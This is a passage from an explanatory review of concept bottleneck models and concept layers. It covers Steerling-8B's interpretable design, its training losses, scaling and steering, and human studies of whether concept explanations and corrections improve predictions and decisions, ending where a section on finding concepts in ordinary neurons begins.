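Random errors make labels too high for some images and too low for similar ones, so they mostly cancel out. But if a model labels every image of water as containing a boat, the errors always occur alongside water features, and training mixes water into the "boat" direction.

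Grounding DINO's 85% looks good only because most concepts are absent from most pictures. The detector often failed to find these geometric shapes, but a unit that nearly always outputs "no" is still usually right. The researchers' own measure of systematic error didn't reveal the problem either. Grounding DINO's labels scored slightly better on it than CLIP's, although they led to far worse answers under the correct rule.

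A small number of human labels can fix much of this. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues labelled 340 images per dataset and used a Gaussian process to estimate a new image's concepts from labelled images with similar features. With CLIP features, this raised the AUROC of the bird concepts to 0.92. On skin lesions it gave 0.88, while concepts from machine labels alone scored between 0.50 and 0.57. For a specialised task, a few hundred expert labels therefore seem more useful than a longer list of machine-made concepts.

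### Concept layers inside language models

A concept layer can also go in the middle of a network, followed by the original later layers. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, did this with a small six-layer language model that turns a text into a vector of 384 numbers. They chose 100 categories from Wikipedia, such as "Nightlife" and "Economy", and ran each category's text through the model's early layers to get a direction for it. If M is the matrix of these directions and h is the incoming activation vector, the new layer computes the concept values Mh and then turns them back into a vector of the original size, M⁺(Mh), where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. They then retrained the later layers to imitate the original model's activations.

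The modified models lost very little accuracy. On Yelp reviews, the original model classified 90.8% correctly as positive or negative, and the modified versions, each with a newly trained classifier, classified between 90.4% and 91.1% correctly. When the researchers kept the original model's classifier, accuracy was between 87.7% and 89.8%. When they turned down the "Economy" value, the classification of some reviews that complained about prices changed from negative to positive. These are selected examples, and there is no count of how many unrelated reviews also changed.

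The linearity problem applies here too. The product M⁺M keeps only the part of h that lies in the subspace spanned by the 100 directions, so any other 100 directions that span the same subspace would give the same output. The accuracy therefore shows that the later layers can work with 100 dimensions, but not that the categories describe how the model processes reviews. Some of the categories listed for Yelp, such as "Potato museums" and "Antarctica", have no obvious connection to the reviews.

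Other designs choose their concepts differently. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept layers at several depths of a text model, but learns the concepts from the task and describes them afterwards. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders for models that handle both images and text often lacked the concepts users wanted. They removed the least useful entries and added a bottleneck for chosen concepts, which by their own measures improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%.

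### Correcting a concept in an unmodified network

All these conversions change part of the network. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), found a way to correct a concept while leaving every weight alone. It needs a small set of examples with concept labels and works in three steps:

1. *Train a probe.* The probe q predicts the concepts from the activations z at some middle layer.
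2. *Edit the activations.* When a user supplies corrected concept values c′, the method searches for new activations z′ that minimise λ·L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term makes the probe's reading agree with the user, and the second keeps the edit small. A larger λ gives agreement more weight.
3. *Recompute the answer.* The rest of the network runs as usual, starting from z′.

In one illustration, a network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter. The probe predicts that the animal is timid and not muscular. A user corrects these values, and editing the activations to match changes the network's prediction to "grizzly bear".

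If a linear probe scores a concept as a·z + b, where z is the network's activations, the smallest change to z that raises the score by s is (s/‖a‖²)·a. Suppose a = (3, 4) and the user's correction requires the score to rise by 5. The edit then adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activations. If the rest of the network depends only on 4z₁ − 3z₂, its answer does not change, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. A correction can therefore have no effect on the answer even if the probe predicts the concept perfectly.

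Laguna and colleagues measure how much corrections help by the average fall in prediction loss, which they call *intervenability*. Corrections to unmodified networks helped on synthetic data, on photographs of animals, and on CIFAR-10 with concept labels from CLIP. On the synthetic data, corrections helped a concept bottleneck more than an ordinary network when the concepts fully determined the answer. When some relevant concepts were missing, the ordinary network was more accurate than the concept bottleneck, and corrections made a post-hoc bottleneck worse.

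On chest x-rays, correcting the concept values in the unmodified networks did not help. The task was to decide whether an x-ray shows any abnormality, and the 13 concepts were mostly specific abnormalities, so the corrections should have helped a network that used these concepts to reach its answer. The researchers suggest that the networks may not rely strongly on them. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. Interpretability methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the activations represented the relevant information almost perfectly.

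Fine-tuning closes much of this gap. Laguna and colleagues freeze the probe and the layers up to z, and retrain the later layers to give the right answer from corrected activations. On the x-rays, corrections then helped more than in a concept bottleneck. The AUROC before any correction also rose slightly, from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck. On synthetic data, fine-tuning made corrections useful with as few as 50 labelled examples. For a hospital that already has a good classifier, this seems more practical than training a bottleneck from the start. But fine-tuning teaches the network how to respond to corrections, so its response is no longer evidence about how the original network worked.

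### What a conversion reveals about the original network

If a converted network keeps its accuracy, its backbone's features contain enough information for the task. This was already clear from the original head's accuracy, and networks converted with random concepts often keep their accuracy too. We learn more about the original network if the concept values match expert labels on new images from the task, because its backbone must then represent those concepts in a form that a simple readout can recover.

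It still doesn't follow that the original network used the concepts, because the converted network has a new head. Of the methods here, only Laguna and colleagues' corrections without fine-tuning directly test whether the original network used them, and the results differ between tasks. Their positive result on animals also has another possible explanation. Every animal of a species has the same concept labels, as with the majority-voted bird attributes, so correcting "stripes" may move the activations towards zebras and tigers even if the network never used stripes to recognise them.

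## Can a large language model be trained with a concept layer, and what does it cost?

A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, and 112 attributes are enough to tell them apart. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of about 100,000. It learns from trillions of tokens that nobody has labelled with concepts. Much of what determines the next word, such as grammar or the name of a character from two pages earlier, would not be on any list of concepts.

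Most earlier concept layers for text were in classifiers, which avoid these problems. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes CB-LLM (Sun and colleagues, 2025) as a step beyond them. CB-LLM adds a path without named concepts beside the concept layer, and uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from that path. Its concept lists were short and specific to one task, such as a list for news articles with categories like sport and business.

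Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea to general text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. It is a diffusion model, whereas most language models write from left to right. In training, it learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is complete.

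### A library of 33,732 concepts

No existing concept list was broad enough to label the training text, so Madsen and colleagues made one automatically:

1. *Tagging.* They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a paragraph or so long. A language model, Mistral Small, gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags for things like its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
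2. *Clustering.* They grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that were incoherent.
3. *Naming and merging.* Mistral Small gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. The researchers then merged near-duplicates.
4. *Labelling.* They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label about 11 billion chunks.

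The final list has about 33,600 topics and just over 120 labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and matters relevant to AI alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts and medicine for 8%.

The labels are fairly noisy. Mistral Small rated how well the smaller model's labels fitted new chunks, and the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. A 3 means the concept is moderately present and a 2 means it is only weakly or tangentially present, yet the researchers counted a 2 as a success. Mistral Small had also written the original tags, so it may have missed its own mistakes. On small samples from the earlier steps, though, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

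Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concept names made sense to people. For 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in text with that label, as measured by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "ballot" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about elections and 0.01% of the words overall, its lift is 20. Nine people saw only these word lists. They reported a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and an incoherent or noisy list in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers had chosen them.

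This is good evidence that Mistral Small can name a group of related words. But the study compared the names with labelled text and did not involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show whether Steerling-8B's "election" unit responds to elections.

### Splitting the hidden state

At each position in the text, the backbone produces a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h directly to its linear head. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

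h = k̂ + û + ε

- The *known* part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. The model estimates a probability kᵢ for each concept, multiplies it by a learned direction Kᵢ, and adds up the results.
- The *unknown* part, û, works the same way with 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself.
- The *residual*, ε, is whatever remains: h − k̂ − û.

In the final version, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones count at each position. Since the head is linear, the score of any token y, called its logit, splits in the same way:

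logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y holds the head's weights for that token. Suppose the model is scoring the token "goal" in a football report. With invented numbers, the concept "football" might have a probability of 0.8 and a direction that adds 2.5 to the logit at full strength, so it contributes 2. If the unnamed concepts contribute 3 and the residual 1, the logit is 6.

The decomposition is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but only because the residual is defined as the remainder. If a random vector replaced the "football" direction and contributed 0.1 instead of 2, the residual would rise from 1 to 2.9 and the logit would still be 6. The sum would be exact for any set of concepts, including meaningless ones like "jurisprudence" in the earlier example of the linearity problem. The share of the logit that comes from the named concepts and the accuracy of their names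 matter more, and both depend on training.

Someone who corrects a concept's value has to keep the original residual, because recomputing it would cancel the correction exactly.

### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight:

- The *language modelling loss* rewards the model for filling in hidden tokens correctly.
- The *concept loss* compares the named concepts with the labels. A label covers a whole chunk, so the model combines its estimates for the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…. For three tokens with estimates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.
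- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the correct named concepts. If it succeeded perfectly and the model also predicted the named concepts correctly, the residual would be zero.
- The *independence loss* penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they hold different information.

The language modelling loss can still cause leakage. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the estimated concepts with the labels before the head used them, much as in independent training. They did this all the time at first, half the time later in pretraining, and not at all by the end. In a trial with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, phasing out the replacement completely during pretraining did not hurt the model's language ability, but the match between the concepts' directions and their names, rated out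 of 5, stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7. They also randomly removed the residual during training, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so that the head would rely on it less.

### What the concept layer costs

In Steerling-8B, the concept layer makes up about 4% of the parameters. In a model with a backbone of about ten million parameters, the same layer would make up 89%, because its size depends mostly on the number of concepts. Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models if the number of concepts stays the same, but they hope to extend it to millions.

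To find out whether the layer makes a model worse at predicting text, they trained small models with and without it. They did this for both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models, and fitted a curve of the form

lowest loss = a × C^α

where C is the amount of computation used in training. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster. For left-to-right models, α was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 and −0.072. They conclude that interpretability has a small, fixed effect on scaling instead of a cost that grows with size.

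The results suggest that the concept layer's performance penalty doesn't grow over the range tested, but they are weaker evidence of how large the penalty is in a large model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the concept list took up most of the smallest models and made them worse, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper. Models without the layer were trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while Steerling-8B used 760 times as many. No eight-billion-parameter model has been trained on the same data without the layer, so nobody has measured the penalty directly at that size.

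Comparisons with other companies' models are a poor substitute because those models learned from different data and used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores on seven standard tests for the base models and on six tests for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
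| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the Steerling-8B base model as within about 10% of the others on average. That is roughly right, since the other six average 57.8, but OLMo 2 scores almost 16 points higher than Steerling-8B. The instruction-following version of Steerling-8B is further behind, at about a quarter below the others' average.

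Some of this gap is unrelated to the concept layer. The pretraining data contained little mathematics or code, and the training schedule hid too many tokens in the later stages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Steerling-8B lost about a quarter of its peak score during pretraining. Training on another 150 billion tokens with a better data mixture and schedule, which the researchers call mid-training, raised its score from 29.8% to 46.4%. A model with a concept layer can therefore be reasonably capable, but we can't tell from these scores how much the layer lowers performance.

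### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also claim that larger models become easier to interpret. They base this on four measures:

- *Concept loss* is the training loss described above, measured on new text.
- *Independence loss* is also the same as in training.
- *Concept contribution* is the share of a token's logit that comes from the concepts, named and unnamed, instead of the residual.
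- *Concept alignment* shows whether the named directions match their names. For each direction, the researchers list the tokens whose logits it raises most, and Mistral Small rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the name.

All four measures improved with more computation in the small models. The researchers then predicted the values for Steerling-8B using two kinds of curve, one based only on total computation and the other on model size and the amount of training text as separate variables.

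| Measure | Better when | Steerling-8B after mid-training | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 1.55 | 2.16 | 0.62 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.876 | 0.915 | 0.844 |
| Concept alignment | higher | 3.77 | 3.87 | 3.97 |

The predictions are close for three of the measures. For independence loss, the model did better than the first curve predicted, which Madsen and colleagues highlight, but much worse than the second curve predicted. The second curve had fitted the small models better, explaining 94% of the variation compared with 75%. The loss then rose to 2.86 after training to follow instructions, so the named and unnamed parts overlapped more in the version meant for conversation.

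The curves also leave a lot of uncertainty about larger models. Those based on computation alone explained only 50% to 75% of the variation between small diffusion models. The 90% interval for where concept alignment would level off runs from about 3.8 to 5, the maximum rating. More training did not always help within a single run. During pretraining, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell, while the independence loss rose sharply in the last third.

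The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. In tests on new text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A model that gave all 33,732 concepts the same probability, 8/33,732, regardless of the text would also have a loss of about 0.002. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the base model, provides better evidence. It reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting the named concepts in new text. The labels in such tests are also automatic, so a high score may partly come from learning the labeller's mistakes.

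### How much passes through the named concepts?

The concept contribution of 0.876 seems to mean that concepts account for most of what the model writes. For each token, the measure is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The numerator includes the unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the named ones, so the total doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to capture whatever the named ones miss, so we would expect a high total even if the named concepts contributed little.

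Because the measure uses absolute values, it can also overstate how much the concepts contribute. If the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure gives 10/11, or 91%, even though the two concept parts cancel out and the final logit of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

The unnamed concepts are also not fully distinct, because the researchers saved memory by building all 101,196 of the concepts' directions from combinations of just 256. In a trial with the smaller model, this lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80 but did not reduce the model's language ability.

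Concept alignment is the best evidence that the names are accurate. The rating of 3.77 is close to 4, the score for tokens that mostly represent the concept, with some noise. The model had already reached 3.73 before any training that directly linked concepts to particular words. So the named directions tend to favour suitable words, but it is unclear how much they contribute to the text as a whole.

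### Steering

If the model uses its named concepts, changing them should change what it writes. Madsen and colleagues steer towards a concept by adding its direction to the hidden states at every layer from a chosen depth onwards. A concept intervention would instead overwrite a value in the concept layer.

They tested this on 72 random concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt, and Mistral Small gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

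| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but made the text worse, so its combined score was lower than prompting's. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers steered toward them, even though the model was designed around its concepts. The logit formula guarantees the effect of a concept's direction in the final step, but steering also has to pass through earlier layers, and pretraining had not prepared them for it.

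Mid-training therefore included four short phases of steering practice. The researchers labelled the individual tokens that expressed each concept in about 400 million tokens of text, and added the concept's direction at those positions. One new loss trained the concept layer to detect the added concept. Another trained the model to give more probability to words typical of the concept.

In two short mid-training runs, the combined score was better with the practice (1.189) than without it (1.088), and scores on standard tests barely changed. The full run raised the score from 1.020 to 1.148, which almost matches the earlier result for prompting. But Madsen and colleagues did not test prompting again after mid-training, which had improved the model in many other ways, so prompting may still work better. As with fine-tuning for corrections, the trained response is also weaker evidence of whether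 the model was using those concepts beforehand.

Steering away from a concept needs a further adjustment. Simply subtracting a direction lowers the logits of the tokens it favours but raises those of the tokens it disfavours. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the positive effects:

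new logit of y = old logit − s × max(0, e_c·W_y)

where e_c is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and s sets the strength.

*Interpretability without actionability*, an outside test on a practical task, had much less encouraging results. The base model was asked to identify patients who needed urgent help. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85. The test then changed the values of 20 concepts in the concept layer for each case, chosen because they were the most closely linked to that type of danger. Setting these concepts to zero corrected 17 of the misses but spoiled 25 of the correct answers. Raising them to high values seen in correctly identified cases corrected 19 and spoiled 24. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and spoiled 29, so there was no sign that the choice of concept mattered.

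The test put Steerling-8B at a disadvantage in some ways. The base model had not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers used a keyword search to judge whether its free-form answers counted as warnings. They also changed values in the concept layer, whereas mid-training had prepared the model for directions added to its hidden states. Still, correcting mistakes through named concepts is one of the main reasons to build such a layer, and it did not work here. Correcting a judgement is a harder task than writing more about a chosen topic.

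### Does interpretability always cost capability?

Madsen and colleagues present Steerling-8B as evidence against many researchers' assumption that a model has to lose some ability to become interpretable. Gao and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", because forcing representations to match human concepts may limit what they can express.

The concept layer's constraint is soft. With the residual included, the three parts add up to the original hidden state, so the layer removes no information and the head receives the same input as in an ordinary model. Any drop in ability must come from the extra training losses, the parameters and computation used for concepts, or the measures that discourage use of the residual. Gao and colleagues describe designs with side channels like this residual as trading some fidelity for capability.

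Removing the residual did lower accuracy. Madsen and colleagues trained a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model without one, so that everything had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The researchers therefore kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

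Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several tests. The two results are compatible because the finished model was trained with a residual that was sometimes missing, while the smaller model never had one. A residual may be more important for training a model than for running it.

Even the stricter version kept its unnamed concepts. A true counterpart to the original concept bottleneck would have to generate text from the named concepts alone, which Madsen and colleagues do not report testing. Such a model would probably do badly, because the named concepts are mostly topics and leave out much of what determines the next word. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, raises a related concern that fixing concepts too early may erase distinctions a model would otherwise learn. Steerling-8B can keep those distinctions in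 its unnamed concepts and residual. Its results are therefore good evidence that a language model can have a concept layer with only a modest loss of ability, but they don't show that it could rely on named concepts alone without losing much more.

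## Do people understand or decide better with these models?

People might use a readable last layer to predict what a model will answer, to find and repair its faults, or to make better decisions with its help. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A doctor may always be able to predict a model's diagnosis, but her own diagnoses improve only if she can also tell when the model is wrong. An engineer may discover that a model relies on the backgrounds of photographs and have no good way to correct this. Even if she can repair the model, it won't help people who reject its correct answers.

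### Predicting the model's answer

Wong and colleagues ran the prediction experiment described earlier with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each task, a worker saw pictures of five randomly chosen features that the head used for one class, along with their weights. The worker chose which of three photographs fitted the class best, without knowing what the class was. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, even if the photograph showed something else.

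Over 1,000 tasks, workers were right 63.0% of the time with a sparse head and 35.6% with a dense one, which is close to guessing. They didn't know the class, so they had to rely on the features. Part of the difference comes directly from sparsity, since five features are a sizable share of the 20 or 30 in a sparse head but a tiny share of the 2,048 in a dense one.

It is less clear how well people would do with a standard network, since the feature pictures in the main paper come from adversarially trained ones. Those networks have clearer features but are less accurate. With a sparse head, the adversarially trained network reached 59.99% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.24% for the standard one.

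### Finding faults

Wong and colleagues looked for misleading patterns by showing workers photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They asked whether the photographs shared a visual pattern, and whether the pattern belonged to the objects or their surroundings. Workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse head.

Some of these patterns were clearly part of the background, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers edited such patterns into other photographs, the model with the sparse head consistently changed its prediction to the associated class, while the model with the original head did so only in some cases.

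They also studied the sparse model's errors on ImageNet and found that setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of them. Workers saw some of these misclassified photographs with pictures of the strongest feature for the wrong class and the strongest feature for the right class, but no class names. They judged the wrong class's feature to be present 70.7% of the time, and to match the photograph better than the other feature 60.1% of the time. When the researchers substituted a random feature, these figures fell to 16.6% and 10.6%. The errors therefore often involved patterns that people could also see.

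This helps a developer reviewing known errors more than a user with a new photograph. The researchers needed to know the right answer to choose which feature to set to zero, and removing that feature for every photograph could make correct answers wrong.

### Removing faults

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether people could repair a model by deleting concepts. They built nine post-hoc bottlenecks, each trained on photographs in which one class had a misleading pattern. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard also showed a cat, but no test photograph of a keyboard did. If "cat" has a positive weight for "keyboard", a keyboard without a cat gets a lower score.

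The participants were 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning. For each model, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and deleted any they thought would make the model less reliable on new photographs. They didn't know what the misleading pattern was, and they learned only at the end how their edits had affected accuracy. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. The table shows accuracy on the affected class.

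| Model | Unedited | Random deletion | People's deletions | Best automatic deletion | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Concepts and residual | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

The automatic method repeatedly deleted the concept whose removal most improved test accuracy, so, like fine-tuning, it needed labelled photographs from the new setting. People achieved over 80% of the automatic method's gain without those photographs. All 30 participants improved average accuracy across the nine models, though only eight participants improved every model.

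This is good evidence that the concept names were useful, since people chose which concepts to delete by name and did much better than random deletion. But the participants were experts looking for a fault they had reason to expect, and the results don't show whether their edits made the other classes less accurate. A residual can also preserve a fault. In a separate test where the researchers already knew the misleading concept, deleting it and rescaling the remaining weights raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points without a residual and 5.8 with one.

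### Deciding with a model's help

The most thorough evidence on decisions comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, which reports two experiments with 705 participants. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The task was familiar, but concepts such as "time pressure" were open to interpretation. In the other, 342 people decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow. Few people know these birds, but concepts such as "striped chest" are easy to see.

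Each model used six concepts and a linear head. One group of participants had no help, a second saw the model's answer, and a third also saw which concepts it had detected. A fourth group could click on concepts to change them and see whether the answer changed. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether they were right. The model was right on eight of the ten.

| Participants' accuracy | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
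|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. But the three groups with help did not differ significantly from one another on either task, so these averages don't show that concepts are more useful than the model's answer alone. A participant who copied every model answer would have scored 80%, only slightly below the best groups.

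People might even do better on emails by copying the model. Its normal accuracy was 92.3%, but the researchers deliberately showed participants more of its errors. The figures imply that participants who saw its concepts rejected about one in eight of its right answers. At that rate, they would do worse than the model alone when it made errors at its normal rate, although the emails in the experiment may have been harder than usual.

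The researchers also excluded 38% of participants from the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed were in the group without help, so the exclusions probably left that group more attentive than the others and are unlikely to explain why it did worst.

### When the model is wrong

Concepts could be most valuable when they help people reject a wrong answer, and the email experiment gives some support for this. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts. The second group did about as well as people who had no help, so the concepts seem to have undone the harm from the wrong advice. People who could edit the concepts did not clearly do better in these cases than those who saw only the answer.

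The sparrow experiment did not repeat this result. When the model was wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall averages imply roughly 70% for people without help, 55% for those who saw only the answer and 50% for those who saw fixed concepts, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When the model was right, the two groups with concepts were right 90% and 89% of the time, and the answer-only group 85%. If anything, fixed concepts made people more likely to follow the model's advice whether it was right or wrong, while editable concepts did so only when it was right.

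### What people do with corrections

Participants were more likely to change a concept the model had wrong than one it had right. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. With emails, they changed 22% and 9%. But most concepts are usually right, so even a low rate of changing right ones can introduce many errors. If the model has one of six concepts wrong, the sparrow rates would fix 0.33 errors per photograph and introduce 0.25, while the email rates would fix 0.22 per email and introduce 0.45. Participants probably made some of these changes as experiments, and some email "errors" may be matters of opinion, since two of the researchers agreed on only 74% of the email concepts when they labelled them independently.

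Corrections did not improve decisions about emails. Accuracy was 82% when participants changed a concept and 83% when they didn't. With sparrows, accuracy was clearly higher when participants changed a concept (88%) than when they didn't (79%). In each experiment, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding these people raised the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, just significantly higher than that of people who saw only the answer.

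The researchers conclude that people benefit when they engage with the concepts. This is plausible, but participants chose whether to make corrections. Those who did may have been more motivated, and someone who notices that the model has missed a striped chest may be able to identify the bird without the model's help. The researchers point out that excluding inactive participants made no comparable difference with emails, which suggests that motivation isn't the whole explanation. A firmer test would randomly assign people to make corrections.

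Some concept names in the sparrow experiment were also inaccurate. The researchers had trained one unit to detect a brown crown but labelled it "crested head", which they defined for participants as a small tuft of feathers. Another unit had learned the colour of the nape, at the back of the neck, but was labelled as the colour of the eyebrow. Participants who corrected these concepts carefully were therefore judging different properties from the ones the model had learned. Given the dataset's true concept labels, the head classified all 59 test photographs correctly, so perfect corrections could have removed every error.

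*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing concepts was more reliably useful than correcting them. In the study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from one of two models. Seeing the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the more accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the other. Letting people correct the concepts brought no significant further gain. Most of the changes people made to the more accurate model's concepts seemed to be experiments, and they tended to make its advice worse. Each group had only 13 people, so the apparent advantage of seeing concepts over getting advice alone needs confirmation. Even the best group did worse than the more accurate model, which chose the right move about 99%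 of the time.

### Evidence from medicine

Furby and colleagues also asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose skin lesions from ten photographs. The model was right on seven of the ten, and the clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. All the clinicians saw the model's concepts and could correct them, so the study can't show how well they would have done without the model.

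Seven clinicians made 93 changes to a model's concept values. The changes generally made those values more accurate, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis, and its diagnoses did not become more accurate. This conflicts with the simulations by Koh and colleagues, in which correcting concepts steadily reduced errors. Furby and colleagues suggest that the clinicians and the model weighted the same concepts differently.

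When clinicians changed no concepts, they agreed with the model's diagnosis on 81.8% of images, more often than its 70% accuracy justified. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original diagnosis on 65.6% of images. The researchers take this as a sign that correcting concepts brings clinicians' trust closer to the model's accuracy. But clinicians may have changed concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis, and an overall rate of agreement close to the model's accuracy doesn't mean that they agreed with the model when it was right.

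Other medical studies often find that clinicians like explanations, but less often that explanations lead to better or safer decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, six of which used concepts. Of the 22 studies that directly measured whether clinicians found explanations useful in their work, 20 had positive results. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong advice, and two of those had positive results. Most studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians.

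The review describes concept-based methods as promising. In its largest example, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a version of a concept bottleneck gave clinicians feedback on ultrasound images. Ud Din and colleagues report that 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged its explanations of anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. Smaller studies in the review found mixed effects on decisions. In one, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concept explanations. In another, concept scores and example images made six clinicians more confident in the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

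A model's predictions may help people much more than its explanations do. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's predictions. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction could easily be due to chance. The explanations used examples instead of named concepts, so the result is only indirect evidence about concept bottlenecks.

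Developers of medical concept bottlenecks still often test corrections without clinicians. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes a cancer-imaging model in which replacing every wrong concept with its true value raised diagnostic AUROC by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for masses. This simulation assumes a doctor who corrects every wrong concept and leaves the right ones alone. In the sparrow experiment, people changed only a third of the wrong concepts and also changed some of the right ones. The model's developers therefore call for tests in which radiologists choose what to correct.

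## Do a few neurons in an ordinary network carry a whole concept?

Developers of a concept bottleneck model decide which unit stands for which concept. Nobody decides this in an ordinary network, so researchers looking for a small interpretable layer have to search for it among thousands of neurons. A search that large nearly always turns up something that looks like a concept, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as a real one.

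### Four tests

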